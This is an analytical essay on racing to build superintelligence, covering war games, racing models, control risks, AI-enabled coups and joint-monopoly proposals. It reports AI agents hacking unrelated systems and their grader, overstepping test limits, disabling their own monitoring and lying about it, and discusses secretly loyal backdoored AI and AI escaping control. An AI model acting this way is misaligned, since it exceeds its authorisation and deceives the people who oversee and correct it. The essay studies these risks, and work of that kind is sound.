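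Abecassis saw a different pattern in two exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players for the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but the players carried on with them. He hadn't seen even physical attacks stop AI development in any game, though he admits the sample is small.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought being first brought a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. This fits the RAND study's emphasis on beliefs.

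These games can't show how often a real race would end in war, because players know that nobody will die and the organisers decide how well sabotage works. They are better evidence that people playing the losing side readily think of sabotage. The games also took place before the AI progress of 2026, so players had to imagine much that has since happened.

### What this does to the value of racing

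The possibility of attack makes racing less attractive because it adds a risk of war and lowers the chance of a monopoly. In the illustrative single-state calculation, where a lasting monopoly is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, racing was worth 0.544. That assumed a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if catastrophe was avoided, a 60 per cent chance of a monopoly. In the table, which shows how the possibility of attack changes this result, the 20 per cent is taken to exclude nuclear war with a rival. The last column gives the chance of keeping superintelligence under control at which restraint would be as good as racing.

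| Response of the rival | Value of racing | Chance of control that restraint needs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.54 | 62% |
| 5% risk of nuclear war | 0.52 | 57% |
| 10% risk of nuclear war | 0.49 | 53% |
| Sabotage cuts the chance of a monopoly to 45% | 0.45 | 45% |
| The same sabotage and a 5% risk of nuclear war | 0.43 | 41% |

In this example, sabotage that lowers the chance of a monopoly by a quarter weakens the case for racing as much as an 18 per cent risk of nuclear war. The low probability of war should therefore reassure advocates of racing only a little. Quiet sabotage is much more likely than war, since governments already spy on and hack one another's computers, and it could be enough to change the decision.

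These figures compare racing with restraint that provokes nobody. A state that holds back might still be attacked by a rival that had won the race and wanted to keep its monopoly. But the ability to sabotage a secret project would also help to enforce an agreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, because a state tempted to cheat would know that others could wreck what it built. An advocate of racing who dismisses treaties as unenforceable would have to explain why sabotage would be too weak both to enforce a treaty and to stop an open American bid for monopoly. If sabotage is that weak, the racing state would also struggle to stop everyone else.

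## Whether a racing state would keep control of its AI

A monopoly on superintelligence benefits a state only if the superintelligence does what the state wants. If it doesn't, it can stop the state that built it as well as everyone else. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might end up at the top of it instead. A monopoly would also make an escape harder to recover from, because no other country would have a superintelligence that it might be able to use against the runaway system.

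An AI that could defeat armies would probably have to pursue goals without waiting for instructions. Katzke and Futerman write that its developers may specify the wrong goals, or that it may learn different goals from the ones they specified. Power is useful for almost any goal, so even an error that looks harmless could lead a capable AI to seek power.

A government might accept this risk knowingly. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate. A state that cares only about its survival, and regards those outcomes as equally bad, will accept the 10 per cent risk. But racing can change both probabilities, because haste makes loss of control more likely and may lead China to race too.

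### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known model of this trade-off. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster.

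Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s. A team that takes slightly less care than the others raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

s = μ / (ne),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

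If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the least care.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let Δ be the gap between them. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must accept a safety level below s − Δ. It prefers that to losing, which is worth s(1 − e), only if s is greater than Δ/e. The most care the leader can take without tempting the runner-up is therefore

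s = Δ / e.

The table gives the average risk of disaster that these formulas produce when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both tend to raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't take much care without risking its lead. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in parts of this table, but not always. If μ is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a risk of 33 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when everyone knows both. Extra teams can lower the risk when enmity is very low. With private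 knowledge, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.05, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 37 to 31 per cent, because the best of five teams is likely to be more capable and can take more care.

The percentages themselves mean little, since the scales are arbitrary. The model also assumes that any team could make its AI perfectly safe by giving up enough speed. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a very patient team might fail.

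### When the prize is too large

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

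In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every firm loses 20 if doom occurs, whichever firm causes it. If the prize for winning is 4, firms take some care and the risk of doom is 10 per cent, so the winner can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. If the prize is 10, firms hurry and the risk is 40 per cent, so the winner can expect only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Every firm would then be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win faces the same risk without the chance of the prize and can expect −8, so each firm keeps racing.

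Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. Whether it also makes doom more likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

### States instead of companies

If governments took over the race, a national project could merge the leading American companies, leaving perhaps two serious competitors in the world. But governments would probably fear each other's victory more than companies do, since a company can survive a competitor's success. That greater fear could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. In the table above, when everyone knows all the capabilities, the risk is 67 per cent both for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with an enmity of 1.

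The prize would also be larger than the market a firm competes for. A state that expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world is competing for something close to the largest prize possible. If there is a critical prize size for states anything like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find for firms, the prize in a race for a monopoly is probably above it.

A government has some advantages over a company. It can make every developer in its territory slow down at once, although no higher authority can make both the United States and China slow down. It can also pay for safety work that earns nothing. A public project could be the cautious developer that helps in the model, but a racing state has by definition given up that caution.

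Secrecy may not make a racing state more careful. Teams in the Armstrong model take more care when they know less, but they still know the range of capabilities their rivals could have. A government that knows nothing about a secret foreign project may assume the worst, and then it will behave like a team that knows it is behind.

### Rapid progress and loss of control

Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect problems with control even if nobody neglects safety. To provide a decisive military advantage, a superintelligence would have to overcome today's armed forces, every other advanced AI that existed when it was built, and any likely coalition of rivals. An AI that far ahead would probably have improved extremely quickly, for instance because AI had taken over AI research. Control is hardest during such rapid improvement, because methods that work on one system may fail on a system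 many times more capable, and developers would have little time to find new ones. Losing control would also do more damage, because an AI that can defeat the great powers can defeat the state that built it.

The claim about damage is true almost by definition, but the claim about likelihood is less secure because a state might also gain a decisive advantage by pulling ahead slowly. Katzke and Futerman think rivals would then intervene or keep pace. That is likely but not certain. In many of Sytsma's simulations, the leader took about ten years to pull far ahead, and nuclear-armed rivals might not dare to attack during that time.

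A state with a long lead could also pause just before the fastest phase of AI progress, use its lead to work on ways to control its AI, and then continue. It would still have to go through that phase, and some problems might appear only then.

The argument therefore doesn't rule out a monopoly that stays under control, but it does mean that winning and keeping control aren't separate gambles. Suppose that very fast and slower progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the state has a 50 per cent chance of keeping control and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of a monopoly. With slower progress, the figures are 90 and 10 per cent. A planner who multiplied the average chance of control (70 per cent) by the average chance of a monopoly (45 per cent) would get about 32 per cent. The true figure is

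0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.245,

or about a quarter. These numbers are invented, but any government that estimates the two chances separately will make the same kind of mistake if Katzke and Futerman are even partly right.

### How well developers control AI now

In 2026, developers had serious trouble controlling AI systems much weaker than superintelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the system grading it.

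Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess, and Anthropic is a competitor, but he also says that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

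Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

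OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

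These failures are much less serious than an AI seizing power. Still, recklessness and dishonesty would be far more dangerous in a system that people couldn't overpower. The shelved model is more encouraging because it shows that a developer in a close commercial race can find a fault and hold a model back. That would be much harder for a government that thought its rival was weeks from permanent dominance. If its project were secret, outsiders might never learn that the tests had gone badly.

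Surveys of experts predate these events, and the large one that Roussel and colleagues drew on is from 2023. Since then, researchers have gained much more capable systems to study but have also seen more of what can go wrong, so it isn't obvious which way the results of a new survey would shift.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a country should respond to this danger by racing early so that it can be careful later. A country that is two years ahead as it approaches superintelligence can spend some of that time on safety and still finish first, but a country that is only two months ahead can't. On this view, slowing down too soon is reckless because it leads to a close race at the most dangerous point.

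This is a good argument, and the Armstrong model supports it. When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team and e is the enmity between teams. Doubling the lead therefore doubles the leader's safety, until it reaches full safety.

There are also reasons to do much of the safety work late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, point out that researchers learn more from systems that resemble the ones they will eventually have to control, and that capable AI can do some of the research itself. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 calls for a pause. He writes that the models of that time were so weak that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

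But a leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead to work on alignment. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team responsible 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the promise. A state would face the same temptation to neglect alignment work, with more at stake, particularly if it wasn't sure how large its lead was.

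A state that wants a monopoly must also use part of its lead to gain the ability to stop everyone else. The table generously assumes that this takes three months. It compares the remaining time with one or two years of safety work, because Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Time left for safety | Share of one year's work | Share of two years' work |
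|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 25% | 13% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 75% | 38% |
| 24 months | 21 months | All of it | 88% |

Two-year leads are hard to find. In November, Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nobody has a reliable figure for the American lead over China, but the two countries' best public models are only months apart.

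AI might let the state do more alignment research in the months available. If it worked ten times faster than people do, three months of its research would equal two and a half years of theirs. The state would have to use its AI for safety rather than for making the next system more powerful, and a close rival would make that difficult. It would also need some way to check the results, since it wouldn't yet know how to trust the kind of AI that produced them.

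### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down without giving up the American lead. He cited the swarm incident and AI's growing role in building its successors, which he said had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

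Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific about what the law should require. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because pausing might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. As Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports, he would also let government agencies block the training of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their capabilities. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones.

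Anthropic has adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The fixes improve security, but the number of issues suggests that the weights were not well protected before.

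These delays are short compared with the year or two Amodei wants. A year's delay would take 26 models at 14 days each, or four to six models at 60 to 90 days each. The real delay would be even shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models while they waited. Slashdot reports that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the six weeks.

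Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's slowdown plan goes too far or not far enough. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that Anthropic's are inadequate. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors. Mowshowitz replies that a company can only lead in this way by racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

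Anthropic's own position invites suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that a group found Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. At that speed, a company that stopped for six weeks would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress in a year, measured at last year's pace. This suggests that voluntary delays won't be enough. It doesn't make Amodei insincere, since a company that slows alone may fall behind.

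According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Bauschard accuses him of warning that AI may escape human control but then assuming, when he discusses China, that it will stay obedient. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and fears Chinese military dominance if those projects avoid them. His doubtful assumption is that the American companies are preventing these risks, since they had disclosed several failures of their own by then.

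Amodei's limit on slowing down also allows less time than he thinks safety work could use. If the lead over China is six months, democracies can slow by six months, which is at most half of that time. He supports export controls, which might lengthen the lead by holding China back. Otherwise, getting the rest of the time requires China to slow down too, which depends on the last of his three steps, the one American companies and Congress control least.

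## Who would hold the monopoly and whether it could be shared

A superintelligence that stays under control will follow somebody's orders. The argument for racing assumes that whoever gives them would use the power acceptably, and its supporters mostly base this assumption on the winner being a democracy.

### Why a democracy might be a better holder

The main reason is that a dictator's monopoly on superintelligence looks worse. No court, legislature or election could remove the dictator even at the start, while an American president who wanted to be equally secure would first have to get rid of all three. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States stayed liberal and democratic.

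The philosopher William MacAskill gives further reasons in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He expects democracies to reflect more on morality and to compromise and trade more, and he thinks few of their leaders want to be autocrats. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Rose Hadshar argue that most of the gain comes from getting away from one-man rule. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, while including all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was lower but still 31 per cent.

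These arguments mostly concern how democracies treat their own citizens. Foreigners can't vote a government out, and Britain, France and the United States all ruled colonies while holding elections at home.

Democracies also change their leaders, so the monopoly would pass to whoever won the next election. Suppose each presidential term carried a 2 per cent chance of a president who would use superintelligence to stay in power for good. The chance of at least one such president in twelve terms would be about 22 per cent (1 − 0.98^12). At 5 per cent a term, it would be about 46 per cent. A monopoly held by a dictatorship is worse, because it starts with a ruler whom voters can't remove. But the risk from a democratic monopoly grows with each term unless something limits what a president can do with superintelligence.

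### How a national monopoly could become the rule of a few

Rulers need soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hesitated, and enough members got inside to vote within hours to end martial law, whereas obedient robots could have kept them out.

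*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a person or small group could seize power once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. A head of government could have AI replacements built to obey him personally, so that he no longer depended on people who might refuse his orders. Someone with access to an AI's training could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it passed every test but served them when it mattered. Because AI helps to build its successors, it might pass that loyalty on to them. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, with the equivalent of millions of highly skilled strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone else had only older models.

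If one state has a monopoly on superintelligence, the danger depends on how many people inside that state share access to it. Nuclear weapons never raised this problem to the same degree, because superintelligence would be as useful against domestic opponents as against foreign ones. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), observes that a president couldn't realistically become dictator by threatening to bomb cities that voted the wrong way.

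Katzke and Futerman conclude that democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control. They draw on an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about republicanism, the tradition of protecting the public by dividing and limiting power. If superintelligence gives its controllers so much power that no limit is credible, the public can at best hope for an enlightened despot, the situation the American founders were trying to avoid.

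This may be too pessimistic. A modern army could already crush almost any civilian opposition, but its members' own loyalties help restrain it. If several institutions each controlled part of a superintelligence, they might restrain one another in a similar way. But they would have to divide control early, because anyone who already had full control could refuse to share it.

Wide access has its own dangers. According to *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, the spread of AI that is good at hacking reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. A small group could do a lot of harm, but to hold power afterwards it would have to defeat opponents who had the same tools, which a monopolist wouldn't have to do.

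### Safeguards under secrecy and haste

One safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. The refusal has to be hard to remove, so several institutions would need to approve any change to it. A racing government has reasons to dislike this safeguard, because it wants military AI that obeys at once, and because an AI that sometimes overrules its commanders may also resist correction if its training has gone wrong. Developers might find a way to make AI that accepts correction and still refuses to join a coup, but they would need time to test it.

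Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want independent experts to look for secret loyalties by auditing how developers trained the AI and testing the result. In a secret project, few people would have clearance to do this, and most of them would work for the officials they were supposed to check. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that full openness about training would make secret loyalties much harder to insert, but admits that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China, which a racing government would be unlikely to accept.

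Congress, the courts and inspectors could have their own access to the best AI, so that anyone planning a coup would face opponents with equally good AI. But each additional user is another person who might leak it. The project could let them use the AI remotely without giving them the weights, but then whoever ran the project could cut them off.

Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised system couldn't take over the whole army. This only works if several suppliers exist, and a government in a hurry may want to merge them.

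### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but perhaps with less benefit than expected, because regulation could slow that race anyway and companies sometimes compete to look safer by publishing safety research or scrutinising one another's systems. But *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many projects.

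Pooling the West's computing power in one project could help or hurt it in the race with China. The project might gain a lead long enough to allow a pause later. But bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could slow it, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

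A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before it was ready for them. If each of three projects had an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 per cent. Merging the projects would reduce the risk of theft as long as the merged project's risk stayed below 27 per cent. Forethought expects merging to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the resources and would try harder. This is a real advantage for someone who mainly fears that superintelligence will reach terrorists.

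A drawback of merging the Western projects is that no other Western project would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and the merged project would work much more closely with the president. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies. But a government can drop such rules, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and thinks nobody should be very confident that it would do good.

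That seems right for a country that only wants a lead. A country that wants a monopoly has a harder choice, because it has to prevent leaks, and the easiest way to do that is to give fewer people access.

The table compares the possible holders, assuming that they keep control of the AI.

| Holder | What might restrain it | Who would have little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| A private company | Its government, until the company became stronger | Nearly everyone except its leaders and largest shareholders |
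| An authoritarian state | Rivals within the ruling group | Most of its citizens and all foreigners |
| A democratic state | Courts, legislators and voters, while they can still enforce their decisions | All foreigners |
| A group of democracies | The other members | Everyone outside the group |
| The United States and China jointly | Each other | The rest of the world |

MacAskill and Hadshar consider a company the worst choice among Western holders, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. They also expect the government to take over any company that got close, which would create a government project set up in haste and without foreign partners.

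### What a monopolist could promise outsiders

Most people live in countries that wouldn't hold the monopoly under any likely arrangement. Vashistha (2026) observes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that these countries already have little say in how AI is built and governed. MacAskill and Hadshar want the holders to offer these countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly for fairness and partly because countries that expect to lose their independence may steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack.

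MacAskill has drafted a treaty under which non-member countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

The promise of money is easier to believe than the promise to respect sovereignty. If superintelligence made its owners a hundred times richer, they could pay every other country generously and hardly notice. The promise to respect sovereignty has the same weakness as an American promise to leave China alone, since nobody could enforce it against a dominant state. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine could at least turn to other powerful countries,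 but under a monopoly there would be none.

Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, for instance if a state built a treaty into its AI. But a country without superintelligence would find it even harder than China would to check that the AI it inspected was the one in use.

The monopolist also can't promise outsiders full independence, because it has to stop them from building superintelligence in their own countries. In MacAskill's draft, a country loses its good standing if it trains a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission. He expects this limit to change as algorithms improve. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the limit would have to fall below 5 × 10^24 within three years to rule out the same capability, and the monopolist would have to monitor many more computers abroad.

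Outsiders could rely more on benefits they received before the monopolist became dominant, such as secure software, medical defences and the ability to produce both themselves. They could rely even more on a share of control over the superintelligence.

### The plans of 1946

While the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons, it proposed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published the plan in March 1946. A group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, wrote most of it. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

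The advisers doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants owned by rival governments, because a reactor built for peaceful purposes can also make plutonium for bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself, leaving only safer work to governments. Anyone else who built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm the others, which would still have plants on theirs.

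The same reasoning favours a joint project over an ordinary treaty on AI. Inspectors may be unable to tell a harmless training run from a dangerous one, but if only the joint project is allowed to do large runs, any other large run is a violation.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The Soviets also refused to give up their veto, and feared that an authority with a Western majority would run Soviet industry.

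In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 25 December the Soviets started their first reactor. A few days later the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent.

Baruch's terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb whatever anyone offered. The technology was fairly easy to control, but the transition was harder because the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. Countries that agreed on a joint AI project before anyone had superintelligence would avoid the worst of this problem, though the United States would still have to give up some of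 its lead.

### A joint monopoly on superintelligence

Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, had already proposed sharing control of AI in this way, through a Multinational AGI Consortium and a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. MacAskill has worked out a more detailed version based on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Other countries, including China, could buy a share.

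MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to share a monopoly because it would gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that make the chips, or to build a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to avoid depending on American airliners.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the votes. The other founders would share 15 per cent, and another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies wouldn't get votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model and what values it should have, would need two-thirds of the votes.

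That protection could fail if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only governments' shares counted. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or about 68 per cent of the votes, and could also decide the major questions alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but his draft treaty omits that requirement.

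The physical safeguards would probably restrain the US government more than the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. He has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks the intelligence explosion may be milder and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

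A project like this makes it harder for one country to become a dictatorship with superintelligence, but it doesn't necessarily end the race. China could join a project dominated by Washington only as a junior partner, so it would have nearly as much reason to race or attack as if the project were purely American. Giving China an equal share would remove much of that reason, but MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Other countries would be better partners for protecting democracy, but ending the race depends on China's consent.

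MacAskill has also proposed a global convention, which would require less of each country. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI work for a month once experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused, and didn't steal weights or attack, could send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space. A country with a lead of several months could pause for a month without losing it. But if it was still ahead when the month ended, it might soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties it had signed. MacAskill suggests that the delegates could make any further AI development an international project, which would again raise the question of who controls it.

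### A deal that avoids a monopoly

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Each country would regulate its own companies and publish its AI research, and the others would check what it was doing. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo calls a monopoly on AI terrible and says that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. They would all pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and go on to superintelligence only when they knew how to align it.

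*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which companies would publish their algorithms but keep the weights closed. In the scenario's default forecast, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months, so a secret project with stolen or published weights could get there very quickly. The governments would give up a monopoly on advanced AI but would still have to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence.

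Countries would build far more computing power during the deal, so if it collapsed, a new race would be even faster. To prevent this, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its computers rather than let the other capture them. This resembles the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among countries, but it goes further by putting each power's machines within its rival's reach. Both armies would probably dislike the idea. Kokotajlo thinks that if the destruction failed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times more computing power.

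Kokotajlo compares the deal to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. But the same two governments couldn't agree on atomic energy in 1946, after they had defeated their common enemy. The comparison holds only if Washington and Beijing come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy. The scenario puts the chance of its plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates that the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if it did.

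*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until they can proceed safely, while leaving today's safe uses alone. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for a full pause but predicts that it would collapse within about a decade. If that prediction is right, the pause would end in another race unless countries used the time to agree on what should follow.

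### What would defeat a joint monopoly

The great powers can't hold superintelligence jointly unless they all agree to. In 1946 the Soviet Union's refusal was enough to defeat a joint monopoly on nuclear technology, which was relatively easy to control. A group of democracies could still share superintelligence without China, and its members could restrain one another, but they would probably have to race.

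If superintelligence becomes cheap enough for small groups to build, a joint monopoly would fail too, though probably later than a national one. Member governments could search their own territory with inspectors and warrants, while a single foreign power would need spies. Suppose this raised the chance of stopping each attempt from 99 to 99.9 per cent. With thirty attempts, the chance of stopping them all would rise from 74 to 97 per cent. With a thousand, it would rise from almost nothing to about 37 per cent, so at least one would probably still succeed.

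Sharing a monopoly could either reduce or increase the risk of theft. Countries with a share have less reason to steal, but nine governments employ more people whom a spy could recruit than one government does. MacAskill proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founding countries. Doing so would protect stored copies better than working ones, because the computers running the model need the complete weights.

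If control can last for some years but not forever, a joint monopoly has an advantage over a national one because its members can agree at the start that it will end. A national monopolist would have to give up its power voluntarily. MacAskill's draft requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The other members could hold the United States to that deadline only if they could still shut down the data centres when the deadline arrived.

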